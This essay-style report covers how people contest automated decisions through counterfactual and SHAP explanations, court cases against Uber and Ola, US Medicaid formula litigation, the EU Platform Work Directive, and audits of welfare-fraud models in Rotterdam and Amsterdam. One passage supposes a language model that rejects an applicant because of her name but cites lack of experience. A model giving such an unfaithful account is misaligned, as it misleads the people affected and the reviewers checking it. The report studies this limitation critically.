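- **Overruling evidence.** A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history that the detection software never considered.
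- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people.

Freiesleben and colleagues would have deployers tell the person affected when equally good models disagree about her case. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The lender could reply that most of the models still refuse her, so the disagreement seems a better argument for reviewing her application again than for approving it.

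Wrong data are the most practical of the three for most people, but neither LIME nor a counterfactual is a good way to find them. Huang and Grote also call counterfactuals inefficient for detecting data errors. The applicant needs to see the actual data. A plain statement of the data or the rule was enough for Catherine Taylor and for the Australians with mistaken welfare debts.

### Contesting a decision

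The proofs concern people who accept the deployer's standards but say it misapplied them. Someone who objects to the standard itself may only need to learn what that standard is. Huang and Grote also use a less demanding test for success. They hold that information lets a person contest a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not justify overturning the decision.

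The right counterfactual can help someone challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience. A typical generator would report this counterfactual because it is the smallest change that would have altered the result. But Kenji would also have been hired if he were white. This second counterfactual gives him grounds for a complaint, and Huang and Grote argue that he should be entitled to use it even though it isn't the smallest change.

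Kenji's example shows why one explanation rarely serves both purposes. A generator designed for recourse would tell him about things he can change, such as experience, so that he could improve his chances. It would leave out most of the factors that should not count, such as race, sex and age, because he can't change them, but he would need to know about those factors to show discrimination.

There may be too many relevant counterfactuals for an employer to report them all. A rejected applicant might have been accepted as a white man even if changing only their race or only their gender would not have been enough, so combinations of changes need testing too. With two yes-or-no characteristics there are three possible combinations of changes, and with ten there are 1,023. If the employer reports only some of the counterfactuals, it can leave out the damaging ones, which the philosophers Emily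 Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". The tests can also fail to detect discrimination. If a model uses postcodes as a proxy for race, changing only the applicant's race may not change the decision.

Even a relevant counterfactual may need other evidence to support a challenge. Kyle Behm could have used the fact that a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and did not affect his work. His employment record supported the second point, but someone else with the same score and explanation might not have had such a record.

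In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) doubts that technical explanations give consumers much they can use to contest a decision. A bank can formally comply with the law by sending a customer its model's weights, even if she learns nothing useful from them. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". The average weights may even mislead her, since income might account for half of the model's decisions overall while her credit history determined her own case.

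Górski compares the bank to a court. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons for the judgment, and a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same. Górski therefore reads the right to explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account, which amounts to a demand for normative explanations.

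Górski accepts that a judge's stated reasons may leave out the biases and intuitions that shaped the decision. Similarly, a bank that only had to justify a refusal could give respectable reasons that were not the actual cause. Causal explanations can expose the difference. In one of Górski's examples, a model counts an applicant's age of 55 against her, and Górski acknowledges that learning this would give the applicant an argument in court.

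### Changing the outcome

Counterfactuals look most useful for recourse, and advice such as "pay off this loan and apply again" needs no technical knowledge. Huang and Grote say that the change must be possible, which rules out becoming three years younger, and that the advice must account for how a person's circumstances affect each other. A counterfactual that treats income and savings as unrelated may require an impossible combination, or more than the person needs to do, since earning more would also help them save. Even a sound counterfactual doesn't explain how to bring about the change it describes.

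The advice also has to remain true until the applicant acts on it. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues compared two models that made the same decision about a typical person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. An applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice could therefore still fail if the lender has replaced its model. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a certain period, but it would bear the risk that the advice was bad.

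A loan applicant can sometimes satisfy a model without becoming more likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues describe successful recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying fact, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. If she closes a credit card because the model rewards it, she may change only the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that counterfactuals can reveal how to game a system.

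Recourse can also place too little responsibility on the deployer, because only the applicant has to change. Huang and Grote point out that this is misleading if the decision was unjust. Kenji could gain another year of experience and get the job, but the employer would still treat applicants of his race as it treated him.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

If these arguments are right, people will struggle to use explanations, but there is less research on what people do with them. *The explanation dialogues* cites a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on human subjects. A 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues found a figure of 20% for explanation methods in general. In the experiments that Buijsman discusses, standard explanations made little or no difference, but the participants were using a system's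 advice rather than being subject to its decisions.

*The explanation dialogues* is a small study of legal experts. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in data protection law and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants played the part of a bank's legal consultant and looked at explanations for a model that predicted credit risk with about 81.5% accuracy. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked in general and two of three explanations of an individual case: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the program LORE.

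| Explanation | Participants | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SHAP chart | 9 | No | No |
| Individual SHAP chart | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly not |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE rules | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

Participants valued the counterfactuals for different reasons. One thought customers could use them to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they would please customers who wanted to improve their chances, but could not see how they would help customers assess discrimination. One participant said the individual SHAP chart would show customers where to inquire further, so they could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation. A weak explanation may therefore be enough to start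 a complaint, which is the standard Huang and Grote adopt.

Each participant assessed explanations for one applicant whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classed that way. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. This fits the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues that such explanations do not reveal whether a decision was right, although the study was too small to establish it. The study is also not presented as representative of experts in general. It assumed that the bank was honest, and it asked lawyers what customers could do rather than having customers try it.

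Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) are more favourable to SHAP in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model, stability and brevity, then weighted the ratings by what they think each article requires. For Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors with 0.68. LIME got no rating above 3 and got a 1 for stability. DiCE scored well for faithfulness but also got a 1 for stability, because its counterfactuals can change from one run to the next.

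These ratings are judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the three researchers then revised, one by one, in the light of earlier studies. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance with the law. SHAP's high rating for stability assumes that the model and the input stay fixed, but Bordt and colleagues object that the deployer can change the model and the reference data. Faithfulness also means faithfulness to the model, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken decision would get the highest rating for faithfulness.

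Legal scholars and computer scientists have not agreed on a common standard. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) found no method clearly better than the others and warned that explanation duties could become a formality. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber concluded that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Bordt and colleagues add that explanations may persuade people that a decision was objective when it wasn't, but they tested models, not people, so their results do not show how often this happens.

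### Reasons written by a language model

The legal experts complained mainly that the explanations were hard to understand and left out relevant information. Some suggested replacing charts with plain text, which language models can supply. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions are experimenting with models that turn SHAP values, the output of rules or the logic of a policy into a readable account for call-centre staff, compliance officers and others. The paper warns that the account may be plausible without being faithful to the system that made the decision.

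To produce such an account, SHAP turns the scoring model's behaviour into numbers, and a language model turns the numbers into prose. A reviewer can check the second step by comparing the prose with the numbers, but even if the two match, both may reflect a reference group that the lender chose for its own convenience. A lawyer who cannot follow a chart knows that she has not understood it, but she may not notice when she has misunderstood a fluent paragraph.

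If a language model makes the decision itself, there are no separate numbers to compare with its explanation. The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly different questions, and the results were encouraging. But an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular applicant's case. If a model rejected her because of her name but cited her lack of experience, an observer relying on that explanation might still predict its decisions about most other candidates quite well. To expose the omission, someone would have to change only her name and see whether the decision changed.

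### Letting people ask their own questions

Defenders of explanations can accept much of this criticism and change what people receive. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain-language card to each explanation, setting out what the recipient can and cannot conclude from it. The designers must first prove what the explanation method guarantees, which the paper does for counterfactuals in lending and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. For SHAP, the card shows several explanations side by side so the reader can see how stable they are. A card could stop an applicant from reading too much into an explanation, but it would not give her the information she lacks.

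Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend something similar, and also a right to see the data the deployer used. These proposals would take the choice of explanation away from the deployer, which addresses the central complaint of Bordt and colleagues. They would also give applicants a small part of the access proposed for examiners.

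An applicant whose file includes someone else's missed payment could see the entry, set it to zero and find that the refusal becomes an approval. If she also had a bank statement proving that she has never missed a payment, she would have the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think should reverse a decision. If the system recorded race, Kenji could change his and see whether the decision changed.

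Both proposals depend on the person knowing what to ask. Behm could have changed his test result from red to green and discovered that the red result was why he didn't get an interview. But however many questions he asked about his own application, he could not have learned whether the test was screening out other people with bipolar disorder.

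## Advocates, unions and associations acting for affected people

Individual rights generally leave people, like Kyle Behm, able to see only their own case. But bias may show only when somebody looks at everyone a system has judged, as Edwards and Veale argued in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018).

Edwards and Veale also think that individual rights put the work on the people least able to do it. Even requesting one's own data takes a lot of time and persistence. In their account, the people who use such requests effectively are mainly journalists, and insiders who know how the company organises its data. Few people can get legal aid for such disputes. Data protection authorities exist partly to act for individuals, but they lack money, staff and technical skill. The remedy may also come years after the harm. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation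 becomes as empty as consent to a privacy policy nobody reads, while everyone assumes the problem has been solved.

A large group could find out more by using its members' rights together. Edwards and Veale thought it unlikely that people who already struggled with using their rights individually would organise this as well, and wanted outside bodies to do it for them. Uber drivers have since organised in this way with the help of such bodies, though it has taken them years.

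### Permission to act

Article 80 of the GDPR provides for two kinds of representation. Under Article 80(1), a person can authorise a non-profit body that works on data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, and to claim compensation for her if national law allows it. But she still has to notice that something is wrong and find an organisation willing to help. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such bodies to act without authorisation. A body can then monitor a whole industry and pursue breaches that none of the affected people has noticed, but it cannot claim compensation. Edwards and Veale expected Germany to adopt this option and found the British government unwilling.

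Article 80 covers complaints and lawsuits, but a representative usually needs data first to find grounds for either. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, offers guides and tools for retrieving personal data from apps and platforms. The British group Worker Info Exchange helps gig workers do the same. In 2021 it invited them to register for help with requests. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, workers would receive the data themselves and then decide whether to put it into a shared "data trust". A worker could therefore get help with a request without agreeing to share the data with other workers or a union.

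### The French drivers' complaint

The French drivers wanted records of when they had logged in and out, where they had driven, and what customers and Uber had written about their work. They needed the records to prove to employment tribunals that they were employees, not independent contractors, according to *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation. LDH complained that Uber had made the data hard to obtain and interpret.

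Brahim Ben Ali led the drivers, and PersonalData.IO helped them get their data. The association's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), credits its research with revealing that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any opportunity to appeal. By then the drivers' grievance was about these deactivations as well as access to their records.

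In 2020 LDH took a collective complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, and it added to the complaint in 2021. There were 171 drivers behind it. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), under a GDPR procedure that puts one national authority in charge of a cross-border case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines that followed:

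| Date of decision | Fine | Main breach |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers properly about their data |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data outside the EU unlawfully |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Deactivating drivers' accounts by automated decision |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imposed the first fine partly because Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English (*Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). French drivers who had obtained their files might therefore still have been unable to read the notes.

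The third decision concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged them for possible fraud, such as making needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also temporarily deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, and the AP found that it permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. According to the AP, no human took part in any of these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were deactivated. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and that the company has since stopped the violations.

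Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

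The appeal may settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivations. The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it appears to, because it covers only one of about five years and excludes everyone whose account the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. But the AP has not published its own total, as Rijo notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The maximum fine under the GDPR depends on a company's turnover, not on the number of victims. Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, and the maximum fine is 4% of that, or €1.78 billion. By Rijo's calculation, the actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover.

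Fines go to the state, so the drivers receive none of the money. The CNIL has told the complainants the result. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that his group was preparing a class action for compensation. The first fine did not even automatically give the drivers the data they had first asked for. LDH expected them to get access only after the authorities had dealt with Uber's appeal. The complaint probably helped later drivers, who no longer face the automated deactivations, more than it helped the people who brought it.

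### What the Amsterdam court made Uber and Ola disclose

A group of drivers in Britain went to court for their data with support from Worker Info Exchange and their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian competitor. The drivers had asked how the companies' software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the likelihood that a driver was committing fraud.

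The court granted most of these requests but rejected one driver's, as Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The companies had to disclose which factors the software used and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but not all of it.

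The court also rejected Uber's practice of providing personal data as PDF files, since drivers are entitled to data that other software can read (ruling summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, 2023). The format might not matter to a driver checking her own record, but for a union combining the records of several hundred drivers, it can make the difference between an afternoon's work and several months'.

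In the case about deactivated accounts, Uber argued that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated every suspicion of fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than symbolic, and it could find no example of the team talking to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. The drivers needed this finding to succeed because the court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation only of fully automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the wording also allows a broader reading. The Austrian regulator had adopted one in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

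Drivers therefore still have to prove that a decision was automated, a burden their organisations had already complained about in 2021. One driver can hardly prove this with a single deactivation notice, but a union could give a judge fifty identically worded notices, all sent within minutes of a flag, as evidence.

The drivers did not get the information as soon as they won. In October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had failed to comply with the order about the automated dismissals of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber owed the penalties to the dismissed drivers and that the total would rise by €4,000 for each further day of delay. Few individuals could have afforded to keep going back to court for that long.

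### From many files to a common cause

Some questions can be answered only with pooled data. Suppose a driver's earnings fall after Uber introduces "dynamic pay", in which software sets the pay for each trip. The software may have caused the drop, but so may a quiet season or a rise in the number of drivers. She has a much better chance of separating these causes if she can compare her records with those of hundreds of other drivers, before and after the change.

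WIE International, an Amsterdam foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, is trying to do this in court. It sent Uber a formal warning letter in November 2025, with the cooperation of European trade unions (ETUC's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025)). MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reported the resulting lawsuit in September 2026. The foundation obtained trip data through access requests and gave it to the economic consultancy Oxera, whose preliminary results appear in an extract from the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year.

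Uber denies the allegations. The estimates come from a report that the claimants commissioned, and drivers who had lost money may have been more willing to hand over their data. Even so, the estimates are far more informative than an explanation of one fare. They also show that about half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not lose hourly income, which is inconvenient for the foundation.

### Care budgets in Idaho and home care in Arkansas

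In both American cases, the fault lay in the formula itself, and lawyers found it because they could examine more than their clients' letters.

Around 2011, Idaho began using a new formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many people's budgets fell sharply, and the state would not tell them how it had calculated the new amounts. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho and others sued in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. The court made the state disclose the formula, which was a spreadsheet.

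The lawyers' experts then examined how the state had built the formula. The state had first thrown out about two thirds of its records because so many contained mistakes or implausible entries, and the remaining records were a poor basis for predicting the cost of anyone's care. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula took benefits away arbitrarily and so violated the constitutional right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a replacement.

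Arkansas changed its system for allocating home care in 2016. Nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. Under the new system, they entered answers to a questionnaire, and software assigned each person to a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the reduction except by pointing to the computer.

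Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas heard similar complaints from one client after another, which was evidence that the problem lay in the system rather than in any one assessment. He sued on behalf of a group of them. Through the litigation he obtained the software's method and testimony from the people responsible for it, which showed that the software did not count cerebral palsy properly and mishandled diabetes. These errors had affected hundreds of people. An accurate letter telling one of them her answers and her group would have revealed neither error, because the fault was in how the program used the answers to assign the group.

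An early court order in the case, Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood, protected only the clients who had sued. In 2018 a judge barred the state from using the system for anyone because it had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. The state brought in a different assessment the following year. The judgment did not depend on the coding errors, so the state could have corrected them, consulted the public and then cut people's hours lawfully. The lawyers won time, the restoration of care in the meantime and a chance to argue about the next version.

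### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The drivers in the Uber cases had to find one another, obtain the data and pay for their own experts. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some of this easier for people who get work through apps. Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about the automated systems that monitor workers or make important decisions about them. They must explain such decisions, give reasons for restricting an account and have a human review the decision if the worker asks. They must also give workers a way to contact each other that the platform does not monitor. Unions and similar bodies can take part in proceedings to support workers whose rights a platform has violated.

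Representatives can also bring in an expert when the platform consults them about its systems, and a large enough platform must pay for the expert. This comes close to the free experts that Vredenburgh wants affected people to have.

However, the directive gives only employees' representatives the right to a paid expert. Self-employed people get most of the rights to information and review, but not this one. On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled, in a dispute between Uber and the Dutch trade union FNV, that the drivers concerned were not employees. It cited their investment in their own cars, their freedom to choose their hours and refuse rides, and the financial risks they took. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) notes that other drivers could still be employees if their circumstances differ. The directive presumes employment where a platform controls the work, but the platform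 can rebut this. A union may therefore have to win a dispute over whether workers are employees before it can get a paid expert to help with questions about the software.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a state that missed this deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as Uber, and has to rely on the GDPR until her government acts.

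### Who pays, and who gets a case

WIE International does not charge drivers to join its lawsuit, which is paid for by a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital. If the case succeeds, the funder gets its costs back and a success fee of up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members. Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the foundation first seeks both sums from Uber and, if that fails, deducts them from drivers' compensation. A driver awarded €1,000 might then lose €250 to the fee, plus a share of the costs, for which the agreement sets no percentage limit.

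Edwards and Veale foresaw that representation might attract an "ambulance-chasing" industry. A driver who would never have sued alone still benefits, because she is better off with €700 than with nothing and owes nothing if the case fails. But a commercial funder needs cases with many claimants, measurable losses and a defendant that can pay. Tammy Dobbs wanted her hours back, so there was no large sum from which a funder could take a percentage. Her lawyer worked for a legal aid organisation, and such organisations turn people away because they lack staff.

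People who can find each other also tend to be the ones who get represented. Drivers wait at the same airports and join the same online groups, so they can see that others are having the same trouble. People whom a bank has refused a loan do not know who else it refused, and may be too embarrassed to ask. Background-check companies confused Catherine Taylor of Arkansas and an unknown number of others with somebody else, and she had no connection to the rest. For people like her, an organisation's right to act without waiting for a complainant matters more than the right to appoint an organisation. The organisation still needs data, which is harder to get without a few hundred people willing to request it. Campaigning can fill part of the gap, as it did for the Australians with mistaken welfare debts.

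### When the group and its members want different things

Some Uber drivers supported the company against FNV because they preferred to be independent, and a union victory would have changed their status too. The pay case contains a similar conflict. WIE International wants the court to make Uber stop setting pay the way it does now, but about half of the drivers in WIE's Dutch data did not earn less per hour under that system. If Uber's software has moved income from some drivers to others, ending the system may move it back.

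Representatives can answer that a practice may be unlawful even if some people profit from it. Drivers who gained also have an interest in the other claims, which concern the use of their data and their uncertainty about how the software sets their pay. These points seem to justify bringing the case, but they seem less convincing as a guide to settling it. Uber might offer generous compensation in return for keeping its system, or offer to drop the system and pay little. Drivers who have left the platform would prefer the first offer, and many who still depend on it would prefer the second.

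An individual may also need something that the group does not. A driver whom Uber wrongly suspects of fraud wants someone to review her trips and restore her account this week. Her association might learn more by adding her case to a file of similar ones and waiting for a pattern. LDH's complaint took about six years to produce the decision on deactivations. An organisation can reduce this conflict by assigning urgent appeals to separate staff and by telling people at the start which kind of help it is offering.

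### What a driver signs

A driver who signs WIE International's agreement gives the foundation an exclusive mandate. The foundation chooses the strategy, negotiates with Uber and can decide whether a judgment or settlement will bind her. It can amend the agreement or transfer it to a third party without her consent. She may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but if she withdraws after the case has started and later receives compensation, she still owes the fee and the costs. She also promises not to join other litigation about the same claims, so she would have to stay out of PersonalData.IO's planned class action if it covered them.

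Much of this is hard to avoid. A foundation that had to ask thousands of drivers about every offer could not negotiate, and drivers who could leave without paying just before a settlement would make the case impossible to fund. The agreement also lets a driver leave without further obligations if an amendment materially disadvantages her. Still, a driver who signs on her phone between trips may understand these terms no better than she understands Uber's privacy policy. Edwards and Veale's worry about empty consent applies to the people helping her as well as to Uber.

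Other drivers will not have signed anything. The summons covers everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, the UK or five other countries. In Dutch collective actions, people who live in the Netherlands are generally bound by the outcome unless they opt out, while those abroad have to opt in. Opting out protects only people who hear about the case in time. Dutch law therefore requires the court to check the organisation's governance and funding before the case can proceed, and to approve any settlement. A judge can reject a deal that serves the funder better than the drivers, but only if somebody points this out. Drivers who object will need figures to show it, and Uber and the foundation hold most of them.

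## How auditors and regulators check a decision system

An audit systematically checks a system against a stated standard across many decisions. Uber drivers had to collect their data file by file and go to court for the rest. A regulator can often order a company to hand over all of the data, and an auditor who hasn't seen enough of it can refuse to sign a report.

### A gap that no letter reveals

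Suppose 2,000 people apply to a lender, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 800 would repay a loan and 200 would default. The lender's system decides as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 560 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 240 |
| Would default, approved | 50 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 150 | 150 |
| All refusals | 230 | 390 |

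The system refuses 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 30% of those in group B. Every refused applicant gets a letter with a true counterfactual explanation. One applicant learns that an extra 300 euros a month would have been enough for approval, and another learns the same about a year of recorded rent payments. Somebody who read all 620 letters would still not find the gap between the groups, because the letters don't mention which group each applicant belongs to, whom the lender approved, or who would have repaid.

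A reviewer has to decide what counts as a fault before she sees any results. Otherwise she or the lender can pick whichever measure gives the answer they want. She might require the lender to refuse the same share of each group, or the same share of each group's reliable borrowers. Suppose she chooses the second requirement.

She then obtains the application records, including those for refused applications, with the data the system used, the score, the cut-off, the decision and any later repayments. She takes all the records or a random sample, because a lender that chose the files could leave out the worst ones. She also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the lender may never have asked.

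Next she feeds recorded applications back into the system to check that it returns the recorded decisions, since the lender might have given her a different version. She also changes the applications one item at a time. When she moves applicants from group B to group A, the decisions stay the same because the system does not use group membership, so a reviewer who stopped there would clear the lender.

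When she compares the groups, however, the lender refuses 23% of group A and 39% of group B. To trace the cause, she looks for items that often separate refused from approved applicants, and notices that many refused people in group B have no rent history. The lender buys rent histories from a credit bureau, which gets them only from large letting companies. Most people in group B rent from small landlords, and the system treats a missing history like a bad one. When she changes the system to treat a missing history as neutral, refusals fall to 210 in each group.

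A hired auditor can only recommend a correction, but a regulator may be able to order one. The order should require the lender to change the rule, test the new version on fresh applications and reconsider every applicant it refused because of a missing history.

### Loans that nobody made

Nobody could fill in the table above in real life, because a lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. Of the 770 people approved in group A, 50 defaulted (6.5%), compared with 50 of the 610 approved in group B (8.2%). The two groups are equally reliable, and group B has the higher default rate only because the system turned away so many of its good borrowers. A manager who saw only the default rates could wrongly conclude that group B is riskier and that the lender is right to refuse more of its members.

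The most direct solution is for the lender to approve a few refused applicants at random. If it lent to 100 from each group, about 35 from group A and 62 from group B would repay. Applying those rates to all 230 refusals in group A and 390 in group B gives roughly 80 and 240 reliable borrowers, so the reviewer can recover the 10% and 30%. But defaulting harms the borrower too, which is a reason to keep the sample small, and a small sample gives only a rough answer.

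Other methods need no extra loans. A credit bureau may have records of whether refused applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders, though people who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not. The reviewer can also compare applicants from each group who only just passed. If those from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender is probably demanding more of group B. She learns little from this comparison about people far below the cut-off.

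A welfare office looking for fraud investigates the people its system flags, so it learns which flags were wrong but not what fraud it missed among everyone else. Rotterdam partly solved this by also investigating a random sample.

### What each level of access allows

A reviewer may only be able to submit queries to a system and see the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that reviewers should have at least this level of access, because it provides evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and does not necessarily require much technical skill. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that queries alone are very limiting, and recommends adding access to the system's internal workings and to contextual information about it. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access need not be enough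 for a rigorous audit.

In the lender's case, each level would allow something different:

| Access | What the reviewer could do | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented applications and find that a missing rent history lowers the score | How many real applicants have no rent history, and which group they belong to |
| Documents and logs | Compare real decisions across groups and read why managers chose the rule | How the system would treat cases that are not in the logs |
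| Full model and training data | Trace how the model treats missing histories and see whom the training data left out | How staff use the score, and whether refused people would have repaid |

The levels of access are not cumulative. A reviewer who has the complete model but no logs might know exactly how it calculates a score but not how many people it harms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that access to a model's internals typically does not include the training data, so a reviewer has to ask for those separately.

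### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries about systems that look for welfare fraud. According to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only city, out of dozens, willing to share its code. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The city's investigators could ask for bank statements or search people's homes.

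The journalists eventually obtained the model itself. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how they also got the training data, which the city had refused to release but had accidentally left in the code behind some charts. They tested all 315 of the model's inputs in two ways. First, they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Second, they changed only the input being tested, for example by scoring the same people once with everyone set to male and once with everyone set to female. The second test isolates the effect of the input because everything else about each person stays the same.

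When the journalists changed only the recorded sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the top tenth, the journalists' threshold for high risk. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to land there as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several inputs together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth as a single Dutch man. Such tests can create improbable people, like a parent over 60 with a young child, but the journalists got mostly similar results with synthetic data.

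The auditors could trace one likely fault to the training data. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores. But only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore had very few examples from which to learn how to score young people.

The training data also overrepresented people who had broken a rule, deliberately or not. They made up about half the people in the data, whereas investigators found violations in only about 21% of a random sample of recipients. Many people were in the data because somebody had sent a tip or because the city had targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so a model trained on such data may learn whom the city used to suspect.

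The city did not reveal which people in the data had broken rules. The journalists could therefore show that the model scored women higher, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. They acknowledge that some groups might really break the rules more often, although past investigations could also have made it look that way.

The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. According to a *WIRED* article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it.

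### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 inputs to flag welfare applications for investigation, and left out gender, ethnicity and other characteristics that discrimination law protects. The city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, so the city could count the model's mistakes before they harmed anyone.

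Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| What share of the group did it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of those who did not warrant investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
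| Of those it flagged, what share did not warrant investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

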